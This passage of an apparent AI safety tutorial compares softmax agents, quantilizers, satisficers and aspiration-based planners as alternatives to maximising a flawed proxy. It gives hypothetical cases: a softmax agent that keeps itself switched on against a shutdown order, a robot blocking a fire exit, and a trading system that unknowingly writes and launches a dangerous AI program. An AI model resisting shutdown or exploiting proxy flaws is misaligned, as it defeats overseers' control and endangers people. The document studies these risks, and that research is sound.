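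In a simulation by Ortega and colleagues, an agent faces a million plans whose scores are the squares of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. By the formula, a softmax agent with β = 10 looks at about 19 plans and averages 0.89. A maximiser that doesn't know how the scores are arranged has to look at all million to be sure of getting 1. With a billion such plans, the softmax agent would still look at only about 19.

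A more obvious approach would be to subtract from each plan's utility a penalty for the resources used to evaluate it, then maximise the result. Ortega and colleagues object that this creates a new maximisation problem, usually a harder one, and that accounting for the resources needed to solve it creates another, and so on without end.

The logarithm is a better measure of information than of computing time. It rises by the same amount from 10 draws to 100 as from one million to ten million, though the second step takes 100,000 times as many extra evaluations. Many planners also don't search at random. The delivery robot, for example, works backwards and finds the best of its four policies with very little computation. The interpretation is most convincing for large problems with no structure to exploit.

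### Planning many steps ahead

Over several steps, the agent pays the penalty at every decision. The maximum in the ordinary planning equation then gives way to a smoother function:

V(s) = (1/β) × ln Σ p(a | s) × exp(β × G(s, a)),

where G(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. This is the soft Bellman equation. The agent takes action a with probability p(a | s) × exp(β × [G(s, a) − V(s)]). As β grows, V(s) approaches the value of the best available action, and as β approaches 0 it becomes the average over the base distribution.

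Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove that planning with this equation converges just as ordinary planning does. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a planning problem, with states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. Each round of updating shrinks the difference between any two sets of value estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so the planner always arrives at the same values and policy. The proof covers a large family of penalties, including KL divergence. *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* (2026) relies on this theory to show that an optimal policy exists.

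With correct scores, β = 1 and a base distribution that splits evenly between the two actions in each state, the robot takes the main road 99.8 per cent of the time once it is on the street. The street's soft value is 7.31 rather than 8, because it includes a penalty of almost ln 2 for departing so far from the even split. Driving out is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × 7.31 = 5.58, only a little more than the neighbour's 5, so the robot drives out 64 per cent of the time. It earns 5.76 on average, compared with 6.2 for a maximiser.

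Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness, or entropy, instead of penalising departures from an even split. The two differ only by a constant at each decision, but this affects the choice between plans when some involve more decisions than others. With the bonus, the robot drives out 77 per cent of the time, because driving out leads to a second choice.

### How much reward the rule gives up

The performance cost, measured in proxy utility, has a limit with a short proof. Let J(π) be a policy's expected discounted reward and K(π) the discounted total of its divergences from the base distribution. The softmax policy σ maximises J − K/β, so it does at least as well on that measure as the maximiser's policy m:

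J(m) − K(m)/β ≤ J(σ) − K(σ)/β ≤ J(σ).

Rearranging gives J(m) − J(σ) ≤ K(m)/β. If the base distribution is uniform over |A| actions, always taking one action has a divergence of ln|A| at every step. The discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most

ln|A| / (β × (1 − γ)).

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) gives this proof for any base distribution, and Geist and colleagues obtain the same limit from a more general theorem. With 10 actions, β = 10 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 23. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the agent could earn at most 100.

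The limit is lower when the base distribution gives the maximiser's action a higher probability. If that probability is at least one half in every state, the limit falls to 6.9. If it is one in a million, the limit is 138, which is too high to be useful.

The actual loss is often much smaller. Müller and Cayci show that it shrinks exponentially as β grows, at a rate that depends on the problem. An example with a single state and ten actions illustrates why. One action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and each of the other nine gives a fixed amount less, with β and γ as before.

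| Gap between the best action and the rest | Chance of missing the best action | Reward lost, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| 0.21 | 52% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 7.7 |
| 0.01 | 89% | 0.9 |

The agent loses the most performance when the gap in value between plans is about 2/β, where the loss reaches almost half the theoretical limit. When the gap is much larger, the agent rarely makes a mistake, and when it is tiny, the mistakes hardly matter.

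### When planning has more than one answer

A natural mistake with the soft Bellman equation is to leave out the penalty. An agent that will choose by softmax makes this mistake if it values each state only by the reward it expects from its own choices. That value is the Boltzmann average, which is the average of the action values weighted by their softmax probabilities.

Asadi and Littman (2016) show in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* that planning with this average can fail to settle on stable estimates. Planning with the maximum settles because a change in the estimates never produces a larger change in their maximum, and discounting then shrinks it. The Boltzmann average can amplify a change. With β = 1 and two actions worth 2.4 and 0, the average is 2.20. If the better action's value rises by 0.1, the average rises by 0.11, because the agent also becomes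 more likely to choose that action. When γ is close to 1, discounting may be too weak to cancel this amplification.

A fixed point is a set of value estimates that another round of planning leaves unchanged. Asadi and Littman found two fixed points in a problem with two states and two actions, with γ = 0.98 and β = 16.55. The agent could expect to do well later or less well, and either expectation would be consistent with the choices it led to. A standard learning algorithm drifted back and forth between the two without settling. Among 200 randomly generated problems, only 3 had more than one fixed point, and planning failed to finish within 1,000 rounds on only 8.

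Their replacement, mellowmax, takes the logarithm of the average exponential:

mm(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/β) × ln[ (1/n) × Σ exp(βxᵢ) ].

Mellowmax failed on none of the 200 problems. It is the soft Bellman value for a uniform base distribution, so an agent that counts the KL penalty in its values already avoids these failures. The mellowmax value is lower than the reward a softmax agent with the same β earns, as the robot's 7.31 on the street showed. Asadi and Littman close this gap by choosing a separate sharpness for each state. On the street the sharpness would be 0.33, and the robot would take the main road 89 per cent of the time.

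### What a limit on divergence allows

Developers of language models often limit the KL divergence during training, but this gives a weaker safety guarantee than a quantilizer does. The limit applies only to an average, so it can still let one rare action become far more likely, as the earlier comparison with a 0.2-quantilizer showed. The next table compares that quantilizer with the worst case among all policies with the same divergence, 1.61.

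| Chance of disaster under the base distribution | Most a 0.2-quantilizer allows | Most a divergence of 1.61 allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 in 1,000,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 5 in 1,000,000,000 | 9% |

Making the disaster a million times rarer under the base distribution reduces the last column only from 32 to 9 per cent. The softmax rule reaches these limits when the disastrous plans have proxy scores well above the rest, and the rest all have the same score.

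In the earlier example of a million plans, a single flawed plan scored 1,000 and the others scored between 0 and 10. At β = 0.01, the softmax agent only slightly favours the better ordinary plans, and the average score of the ordinary plans it picks rises from 5 to 5.08. Yet it picks the flawed plan 2 per cent of the time, and its expected true utility is about −200. Its divergence is only 0.18, while a 0.01-quantilizer has a divergence of 4.6 but picks the flawed plan once in 10,000 attempts. At β = 0.02, the softmax agent picks the flawed plan 99.8 per cent of the time.

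Designers can repair some of this by capping the scores. If all scores lie within a range of width R, the softmax rule makes no plan more than exp(βR) times as likely, which is the same form of guarantee as the quantilizer's. But softmax achieves a lower average score under the same limit. Suppose proxy utility is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base distribution. With β = 5, no plan becomes more than about five times as likely, the same as for a 0.2-quantilizer, but the softmax agent averages 0.81 and the quantilizer 0.90. If β rises to 13.6, the two agents diverge equally from the base distribution and the softmax agent averages 0.93, but the best-scoring plans are now almost 14 times as likely. Softmax is the best rule for a designer who wants to limit average divergence, while quantilizing is best for one who wants to limit the largest increase in any plan's probability, for example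 because of the risk of rare disasters.

### Which errors the rule withstands

The softmax rule protects against some mistakes in the reward. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that an agent that maximises reward plus entropy also maximises its worst-case reward over altered reward functions that are not too much lower than the original.

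Their simplest example has two actions, worth 2 and 1. Suppose an adversary may change both rewards as long as the average of exp(old reward − new reward) over the two actions is at most 1. An agent that always takes the first action can receive as little as 1.31, because the adversary can cut that reward and stay within the limit by raising the one the agent never collects. A softmax agent with β = 1 takes the first action 73 per cent of the time and averages at least 1.62. The adversary's best response to it is to make both actions worth 1.62.

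The derivation of the softmax rule extends this to any base distribution. Let c(a) again be an action's hidden cost. Putting c in place of U in the first derivation shows that, for every policy π,

expected true utility ≥ F(π) − (1/β) × ln Σ p(a) × exp(βc(a)).

The softmax rule maximises F and therefore this guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the average of an exponential of the hidden cost, while the quantilizer's depends on the plain average. Many small errors weaken either guarantee only slightly, but one large error can weaken the softmax guarantee far more. In the million-plan example, the flawed plan has a hidden cost of 11,000, which averages only 0.011 over all the plans, so a 0.01-quantilizer loses at most 1.1. For a softmax agent with β = 0.01, the exponential is so large that the agent is guaranteed only a true utility of about −9,600.

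Eysenbach and Levine also tested the theorem on four simulated control tasks. Ordinary and entropy-maximising agents both did well on the original reward, but only the entropy-maximising agents did well on the worst reward in the permitted set. Since the adversary chose rewards only from the set that the theorem covers, the experiment confirms the theorem but provides little evidence about the mistakes designers actually make. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that the protection requires a large weight on entropy, which means a low β and a larger loss of performance.

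### Does a competitive planner need argmax?

One pessimistic argument in AI safety holds that competition will force developers to build maximisers, and that a maximiser will exploit any flaw in its utility function. Some critics reject the first premise. They argue that uncertainty compounds with every step of a plan, because the world is unpredictable and the planner has to approximate, so estimates of distant value are mostly noise. Picking the plan with the highest estimate would then select for noise, so a capable planner would use something closer to softmax. They also argue that, far enough ahead, the best plan under nearly every utility function is to keep as many options open as possible. The effect of small flaws in the utility function would then shrink with distance instead of growing.

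The reply is that replacing maximisation with softmax doesn't remove the danger. If a flawed utility function scores staying switched on 10 points above obeying an order to shut down, a softmax agent with β = 1 disobeys 99.995 per cent of the time. Critics answer that this example assumes a serious flaw, when the dispute was about small ones. But a utility function can be correct about 999,999 plans in a million and still lead a softmax agent to disaster. It is also a concern if agents with very different goals all try to keep their options open, since being switched off closes most of those options.

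Argmax on noisy estimates does select for noise, as critics say, but softmax corrects this poorly. In the earlier example, two options score 2 and 3, but the second estimate is so much noisier that the options are really worth 1 and 0.75 on average. A maximiser that uses the raw scores takes the second and gets 0.75. A softmax agent with β = 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time and averages 0.82, which is worse than the 0.875 from tossing a coin. A maximiser that first corrects the scores for noise gets 1. The theory of planning with errors doesn't favour softmax either. Geist and colleagues found that their limit on the damage from approximation errors was "no better nor worse" than the one for ordinary planning, and said it doesn't explain why such algorithms work well in practice.

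Part of the explanation is that randomness helps an agent explore while it learns. In a simulated taxi problem, Asadi and Littman compared softmax agents with one that usually took the action that looked best and otherwise chose uniformly at random. That agent rarely delivered all the passengers, and the softmax agents received much more reward. This is a good reason to train with a soft rule, but the agent could still switch to maximising once it has learned.

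Competition would also push β upwards. With ten actions and a uniform base distribution, β has to be about 230 to guarantee a loss of at most 1 per cent of the maximum reward. At that value, an action that scores just 0.1 higher than another is about ten billion times as likely to be chosen. The bound is loose, so a lower β is enough for many problems. But a softmax agent that gives up almost no proxy utility will usually make almost the same choices as a maximiser, including the mistaken ones.

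## Can an agent aim for good enough instead of best?

Quantilizers and softmax agents treat a higher proxy score as better, and a parameter limits how hard they pursue it. Designers could instead decide in advance what score is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon described this way of choosing in the 1950s and called it satisficing, from "satisfy" and "suffice". A satisficer looks through its options and takes the first one that reaches the threshold.

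Simon was concerned with limited resources, not safety. If one plan in a hundred is acceptable, random search finds an acceptable one after 100 draws on average, however many plans there are, whereas a maximiser may have to check them all.

Hansson and Mayer (2013), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, argue that a good-enough plan may be the best choice once search time counts. To guarantee the shortest path, a route planner has to find it and verify that no shorter one exists, and the verification usually takes exponential time. A mail robot with an eight-hour working day can't spend nine hours computing its route. Even without a deadline, a planner that also tries to save time can't guarantee the best overall result. The ideal search would examine only the states on the best path, but then the planner couldn't tell whether another path was shorter.

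Hansson and Mayer conclude that planners should maximise expected utility with computing time included, which is still maximisation, but with a broader utility function. Their argument supports stopping a search early, but doesn't help when the utility function is wrong.

### Three rules that share a name

"Good enough" can mean at least three decision rules. A satisficer, in the strict sense, accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, but this doesn't settle which acceptable plan it takes. On the flawed proxy, the delivery robot's three plans score 5 for the neighbour, 6.2 for the main road and 7.64 for the alley. With a threshold of 6, both the main road and the alley are acceptable. A maximiser would also satisfy the rule, and so would an agent that built a maximiser to do the job.

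The result therefore depends on how the satisficer searches. Suppose it draws plans from a base distribution p until one meets the threshold. If the acceptable plans have total probability q under p, it takes each of them with probability p(a)/q, which makes it a quantilizer. With the human couriers as the base and a threshold of 6, q is 0.6 and the robot takes the alley 3.3 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 7, only the alley passes, so q falls to 0.02 and the robot always takes it. The designer of this satisficer sets a minimum score, and the risk depends on how much of the base distribution meets it. A quantilizer's designer instead limits the risk directly, without guaranteeing a score.

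Another rule maximises the probability that the outcome reaches the threshold t. This is ordinary expected-utility maximisation. Define a step-shaped utility function that is 1 for outcomes of at least t and 0 for all others. Its expected value is

1 × P(outcome ≥ t) + 0 × P(outcome < t) = P(outcome ≥ t),

so the agent has VNM coherence and the drawbacks of a maximiser. As with the capped utility for painting one car pink, it never has enough certainty, so the robot would close a side street to other traffic if that made a delivery even slightly surer. The step function also ignores how bad a failure is. Suppose the designers score the fire exit correctly and set a threshold of 10 for the robot on the street. The main road, worth 8, never passes. The alley passes 80 per cent of the time, so the robot takes it, although its expected value is only 1.6.

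A third rule aims for a target expected value, called an aspiration, and treats overshooting it as a failure too. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, takes this approach. In one of its examples, an AI system that manages the climate would keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing economic output, instead of maximising some function of temperature and output. The project's series of posts, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024), develops algorithms for such goals.

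SatisfIA rejects satisficing because a satisficer still has an objective function where more is better, so it remains exposed to Goodhart's law. An aspiration removes the incentive to push a measure to its extreme, but the measure is still a target, and an agent can hit that target exactly by exploiting a flaw in the measure.

### How an aspiration planner works

An agent can meet any achievable target on average simply by randomising between the policies with the highest and lowest expected totals. If those totals are 6 and 0, an agent aiming for 2.5 can follow the maximising policy with probability 5/12 and the minimising policy otherwise. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, point out that this would be dangerous, because an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate might randomise between causing an ice age and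 causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right average temperature.

Their algorithm looks for less extreme ways to meet the target. It assumes a model with finitely many states in which the agent never returns to a state it has left. Before acting, the planner works backwards twice, once maximising and once minimising, to find the highest and lowest expected total it could achieve from each state and after each action. It then repeats these steps:

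1. For each action, set an action-aspiration. This is the current aspiration if the action's range contains it, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
2. Pick one action whose action-aspiration is at or below the current aspiration and one whose action-aspiration is at or above it.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average of their action-aspirations equal the current aspiration.
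4. Carry out the chosen action and observe the new state.
5. Find how far up the action's range its action-aspiration lay, as a fraction λ. The new aspiration lies the same fraction of the way up the new state's range.

For a new state with lowest value L and highest value H, the new aspiration is L + λ × (H − L).

The post illustrates this with a household robot that buys apples. The robot can stay at home, walk to the market, or take a bus. The bus reaches the market in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings the robot home with nothing. At the market, the robot can buy 3 or 6 apples, so the range of expected apples there is 3 to 6. At home, the range is 0 to 0 for staying, 3 to 6 for walking, and 2 to 4 for the bus.

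Suppose the robot aims for 2.5 apples. The bus's range contains 2.5, so the robot can take the bus. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the robot's aspiration when it reaches the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It meets this by buying 6 apples a quarter of the time and 3 otherwise, so its overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. The aspiration has to rise at the market to make up for the days when the bus is late. If it had stayed at 2.5, the robot would have bought 3 apples whenever it reached the market and averaged only 2.

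The robot could also choose randomly between walking and staying at home. Walking has an action-aspiration of 3 and staying has 0, so the robot walks five times in six and buys 3 apples when it does.

| Way of aiming for 2.5 apples | Chance of 0 | Chance of 3 | Chance of 6 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk five times in six, otherwise stay | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Take the bus | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.1 |
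| Maximise or minimise throughout | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 3.0 |

The general proof that the algorithm works also runs backwards. An action's lowest value is the average, over the states it may lead to, of the immediate change plus that state's lowest value. Its highest value is the same average taken with the highest values. If every new aspiration lies a fraction λ of the way up its range, then their average, with the immediate changes added, lies a fraction λ of the way up the action's range, which is where the action-aspiration lies. The random choice in step 3 then makes the average over actions equal the state's aspiration. So if the starting aspiration is within the achievable range and the model predicts correctly, the expected total equals that aspiration, whichever suitable actions the planner picked.

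Meeting a target only in expectation is a weak requirement for a single important decision. It may be enough for a weekly shopping trip, because the household can adjust the next target to its remaining stock and the errors average out. The planner may also prefer a mixture of two actions to either one alone, which conflicts with the independence axiom.

### Several measures at once

Most tasks involve more than one quantity. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. The aspiration becomes a set of acceptable combinations of expected totals. The set must be convex, meaning any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

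The achievable totals form an interval when there is one measure, but with d measures they form a region that may have very many corners. The planner therefore works with a simpler shape inside that region, a simplex with d + 1 corners (a triangle for two measures, a tetrahedron for three). Each corner gives the expected totals of one reference policy. The planner looks for reference policies whose simplex contains a point that is both acceptable and achievable. Such policies exist whenever the aspiration is achievable.

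In each state, the planner freely picks one candidate action from all those available. It also picks one for each corner of the simplex, to pull the average towards that corner if necessary. For each candidate, it shifts a copy of the aspiration set towards that candidate and shrinks it until it fits within the totals achievable after that action. A linear program then finds the probabilities that give the freely chosen candidate as much weight as possible while keeping the average within the original aspiration set.

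Shrinking the set further gives the planner more freedom in its current choice but leaves less for later ones. One schedule spreads this freedom evenly. With ten steps left, the set keeps nine tenths of its volume, then eight ninths of what remains, and so on until it is a single point.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals end up in the aspiration set, again provided that the model is correct and no state recurs. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. At each later step, the bound on computing time grows with the number of actions and, if the aspiration set is a simplex, with the fourth power of the number of measures, so doubling the measures can multiply the time by 16. They could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies. In 1,000 simulated problems for each number of measures d from one to eight,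 the search needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average. The method takes little computation when the model is small, but a realistic model may have far too many transitions to list.

An aspiration can also limit the probability of particular events. The delivery robot's designers could require the probability of a delivery to be at least 0.95 and the probability of a blocked fire exit to be at most 0.01. On the street, the robot could then take the alley at most one time in twenty. A large gain elsewhere couldn't justify a higher risk, as it could if the designers combined both events in a single utility function. But designers can only set such limits for events they think of in advance.

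In *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, Heitzig and colleagues sketch a hierarchy of decisions for more complex tasks. Dima and colleagues note that a top level could break a task into subtasks and pass these down as aspirations, even if its own goal were to maximise something. Using aspirations in the lower levels therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole system avoids maximising.

### Which of the acceptable plans?

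Many plans usually meet the aspiration, and some may be much worse than others. In the next table, the delivery robot mixes its three plans so that the mixture's average score on the flawed proxy equals the aspiration.

| Aspiration (proxy utility) | Chance of taking the alley | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0 to 19% | 5.5 down to 4.1 |
| 6.2 | 0 to 45% | 6.2 down to 2.9 |
| 7 | 56 to 76% | 3.0 down to 1.5 |
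| 7.64 | 100% | 0.44 |

With an aspiration of 6.2, the robot can take the main road every time, or it can mix the alley with the neighbour. Both score exactly 6.2 on the proxy, but the main road has more than twice the true utility. With an aspiration above 6.2, the robot can't avoid the alley, because only the proxy's flaw makes that aspiration look achievable.

The rule can cause harm even when the scores are correct. Suppose the designers had scored the alley plan at its true value of 0.44 and set an aspiration of 5.5. The robot could meet that aspiration by taking the main road 88 per cent of the time and the alley 12 per cent, using the alley to bring its average down. It would then block the fire exit in about one delivery in forty. A maximiser with the same scores would never take the alley.

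A flaw in the model can also affect the aspirations the planner passes on. Suppose a shopping trip is equally likely to lead to either of two markets, each offering 3 to 6 apples, and the robot aims for 4. It should aim for 4 at both. But if a flaw makes 60 apples seem available at one market, the expected number of apples for the whole trip appears to range from 3 to 33. The robot then aims for 3.1 apples at the sound market and 4.9 at the flawed one. This distortion is modest compared with that of a maximiser, which would aim for the 60, but the planner still relies more on the branch where its model is wrong.

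Dima and colleagues therefore propose safety criteria for choosing among the acceptable actions. The simplest is to prefer low variance in the final total, which would favour walking to the market over taking the bus. Another is to stay close, measured by KL divergence, to a default policy, such as one learned from people, which then serves as something like a base distribution.

A less familiar criterion is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. It is the highest entropy that any policy could give to the future sequence of states. The planner can compute it backwards with the formula

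H(s) = ln Σ exp(H(s, a)),

where H(s, a) is the entropy from the environment's response to action a plus the expected value of H in the next state. For the apple-buying robot, staying at home has a disordering potential of 0, walking has ln 2, or 0.69, because two choices remain at the market, and the bus has ln 3, or 1.10, because its arrival is also uncertain.

Minimising such a criterion would reintroduce the problem that aspirations are meant to avoid, since the planner would search for errors in the criterion. Dima and colleagues recommend using a softmax rule with the sign reversed, which makes actions with lower disordering potential more likely. With a sharpness of 1, the robot's free candidate would be to stay at home 55 per cent of the time, walk 27 per cent and take the bus 18 per cent. The linear program would then mix in other actions to meet the aspiration.

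One safety argument for choosing at random among adequate actions is that a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This is reasonable if harmful plans are rare among the acceptable ones, but they may not be when the aspiration is demanding. A quantilizer limits how much likelier a harmful plan can become, while the guarantee about expected totals does not.

### Learning to hit a target

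The planners described so far start with a model of the world. Heitzig's group first tried to build aspiration-based agents that learn by trial and error, with much less success. An intern adapted both Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the reward to expect after each action, and a version that stores these estimates in a neural network.

In the simplest adaptation, the agent aims at every step for a point a fixed fraction λ of the way from its worst action to its best. It minimises at λ = 0 and maximises at λ = 1. The learning process converges, but λ doesn't reliably predict the total reward. When actions affect only the immediate reward, λ = 0.5 gives a total halfway between the worst and the best. When actions also affect which state comes next, the total may not be halfway. In one small problem it was 20λ², so λ = 0.5 gave 5 instead of the halfway value of 10.

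A more ambitious version adjusted the aspiration after every step, much as the planner does. It showed promise in a repeated bandit problem, where the agent chooses among several options with noisy rewards and its choices don't affect later options. But it often missed its targets in a boat-racing game and in an empty grid that the agent had to cross.

Hitting a target needs more accurate estimates than maximising does. A maximiser chooses correctly as long as it ranks the best action first, even if all its estimates are half their true size. An agent that aims for a particular total needs the sizes to be right as well. Early in training the agent's estimates were too low, so it took the highest-reward actions and overshot whatever target it had. It later learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of each episode. The algorithm also had to learn three sets of estimates at once,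 and each set affected the agent's behaviour, which changed the data used to learn the others.

A cruder method that subtracted each reward from the remaining target was more stable, because the agent could correct an earlier overshoot. Training the upper and lower bounds separately also helped. After 100,000 steps, the two agents that supplied the bounds had stopped changing their behaviour, but their estimates were still too low. After a million steps, the more ambitious method matched the cruder one in the bandit problem and the boat race. It still did poorly on the empty grid, possibly because the two agents had visited different parts of it, though nobody had tested this.

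The group then turned to planning with a known model, which worked much better. Preliminary experiments by Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn the reference policies when there is only one measure.

### Finding an acceptable option by trial

Satisficing has a better record in learning problems where the agent only needs to reach a threshold. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, study a bandit problem in which each option, or arm, pays 1 with a fixed but unknown probability and otherwise pays 0. Their agent gives each arm the score

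n × (m − R),

where n is the number of times it has tried the arm, m is the arm's average reward so far and R is the threshold. It always takes the arm with the highest score.

Multiplying by n makes the agent explore when it is dissatisfied and become cautious when it is satisfied. Suppose the first arm has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and a second has averaged 0.6 over two. With R = 0.7, their scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent takes the second arm, which it has tried less. With R = 0.3, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so it takes the first, even though the second has the higher average.

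If at least one arm has an average reward above R, the agent eventually settles on such an arm, which may not be the best, and never goes back to an unsatisfactory one. Regret is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. Without prior knowledge of the rewards, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi argue that their agent's regret stays finite, but only when R lies between the success rates of the best and second-best arms. The next table shows why the position of R matters, using three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

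| Threshold R | Long-run behaviour | Average loss per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | settles on the 0.9 arm or the 0.6 arm | 0 or 0.3 |
| 0.75 | settles on the 0.9 arm | 0 |
| 0.95 | never settles; takes the 0.9 arm about 82% of the time | 0.07 |

In the last row no arm is satisfactory, so every arm's score keeps falling as the agent tries it. The 0.9 arm's score falls by 0.05 per try on average and the 0.3 arm's by 0.65. The agent always picks the arm with the highest score, so it tries the better arms more often but never stops trying the others.

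For two arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the calculated limit on total regret is about 50. For 0.501 and 0.499 it is about 500, because the agent needs much longer to tell the arms apart. The proof uses approximations that Tamatsukuri and Takahashi acknowledge are not strictly valid, though regret stayed below the limit in their simulations. With 100 arms, their agent also had less regret than several standard algorithms. But the agent had been given a threshold between the reward probabilities of the best two arms, which they call a type of "cheating". Only the best arm meets such a threshold, so the satisficer has to find the same arm as a maximiser would.

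In an earlier analysis, Reverdy and colleagues get finite regret by redefining regret so that losses stop counting once the agent is confident enough, though not certain, that an arm exceeds the threshold. This definition suits a designer who doesn't care about improvements beyond that point.

### What aiming lower costs

The designer of an aspiration planner directly chooses how much performance to give up. If the highest achievable proxy utility is 7.64 and the aspiration is 6.2, the planner gives up 1.44. The designer of a softmax agent chooses β and then has to calculate or estimate the loss. A strict satisficer gives up at most the difference between the maximum and its threshold, and may give up nothing.

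When the measure isn't a utility, falling short of its maximum may not be a loss. A household that needs 2.5 apples doesn't lose anything just because its robot could have bought 6. The loss in true utility depends on whether the aspiration is right and on which plan the agent uses to meet it.

An agent gives up exactly as much performance as it chose to only if its model is accurate. If the bus reaches the market one time in three instead of two in three, a robot that takes the bus and aims for an average of 2.5 apples gets an average of 1.25, while a robot that walks five times in six still averages 2.5.

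An aspiration outside the achievable range has no guarantee. If the household asks for 8 apples on a trip that can yield at most 6, a planner that falls back on the nearest achievable value aims for 6, which makes it a maximiser. An aspiration just below the maximum has almost the same effect, because nearly every plan that meets it is close to the best. If the aspiration is too low, the planner has to hold its results down, which it may do harmlessly or by choosing something damaging. Designers can reduce this risk by accepting a range of totals instead of a single value.

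They would also have a reason to keep raising the aspiration, since each success suggests that more was possible. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi describe how to optimise this way, by giving several satisficers increasing thresholds and seeing which succeed. The best achievable result then lies between the highest threshold met and the lowest one missed. If each new threshold halves the remaining interval, ten trials narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

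## What happens when the rule is applied over a long plan?

In a task with many steps, an agent can apply a soft rule once, to choose a whole plan at the start, or at each step, to choose the next action. A maximiser with an accurate model gets the same result either way, because the best plan consists of the best action at each step, given what will follow. A quantilizer may get different results, because it guarantees only that no option in a single decision becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution.

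### Two games instead of one

Suppose an agent plays two games. In each, it picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution is uniform. If a quantilizer with q = 0.125 treats the games separately, it draws both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. If it treats the pair as one decision, it ranks pairs by their total and samples from the best eighth, the pairs that add up to at least 1.5.

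Quantilizing each game separately gives a higher average total than quantilizing the pair, 1.875 compared with 1.67. Suppose, though, that all the hidden cost lies in pairs where both numbers are above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64. The agent that quantilizes each game produces one every time, so it multiplies the expected hidden cost by 64. The agent that quantilizes the pair produces one only one time in eight, so it multiplies the expected hidden cost by 8.

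The same thing happens over T steps, even when early actions change the later options. The probability of a whole course of events is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the world's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for the agent and for the base distribution p, so they cancel when we divide one product by the other. If the agent follows policy π, this leaves

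Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / p(aₜ | sₜ) ≤ (1/q)^T,

where the product runs over all T steps. With q = 0.5, the limit passes a million after 20 steps. With q = 0.1, it reaches ten billion after ten.

### When harm adds up

This limit is too pessimistic for many kinds of harm. If the worst a delivery robot can do is dent a parcel, the hidden harm from a thousand deliveries is the sum of the harm from each. Each step's expected harm is at most 1/q times its base level, so the same bound applies to the total over any number of steps, as long as earlier actions don't lead the agent into more dangerous situations.

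The assumption fails when the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a building has two fire exits, and only blocking both is dangerous. Human couriers block each exit independently 2 per cent of the time, so they block both 0.04 per cent of the time. A robot that quantilizes each delivery separately at q = 0.1 may block each exit 20 per cent of the time and both 4 per cent of the time, which is 100 times as often as the couriers. A robot that quantilizes the two deliveries together at q = 0.1 blocks both at most 0.4 per cent of the time.

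A more extreme example involves an AI system that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution is a fair coin toss. Unknown to the designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. If the system's trades spelled out the code of a dangerous AI, the computer would launch that AI. Each trade is only twice as likely as under the coin toss, so on the additive assumption the system is at most twice as costly as the coin toss. But the coin would produce the whole sequence with a probability of 2 to the power of −1,000,000, and the system has made it certain.

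A system that quantilized each trade by its immediate profit would almost certainly never spell out the program. But when a 0.5-quantilizer chooses between two equally likely actions, it always takes the better one. So if the score of each trade also counts its effect on later profits, the system maximises over the whole sequence, and it will launch the program if doing so gives the highest proxy utility.

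### What a fixed safety margin buys

Designers who can't assume additive costs have to limit the multiplier for the whole plan. The following comparison is an original calculation, not a published result. It extends the two games to T games and lets each quantilizer multiply the expected hidden cost by at most 8. The base distribution's expected total is T/2, and an agent's gain is the amount by which its own expected total exceeds this.

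A maximiser names 1 every time and gains T/2. A plan-level quantilizer samples from the best eighth of whole plans. The total of T uniform numbers has a standard deviation of √(T/12), and for long plans it is roughly normally distributed. The best eighth of a normal distribution averages 1.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is about 0.48 × √T. A step-level quantilizer has to set q = 8^(−1/T) at every step to keep the product at 8. Its gain is

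T × (1 − 8^(−1/T)) / 2,

which approaches (ln 8)/2, or 1.04, as T grows.

| Steps | Maximiser's gain | Plan-level quantilizer's gain | Step-level quantilizer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
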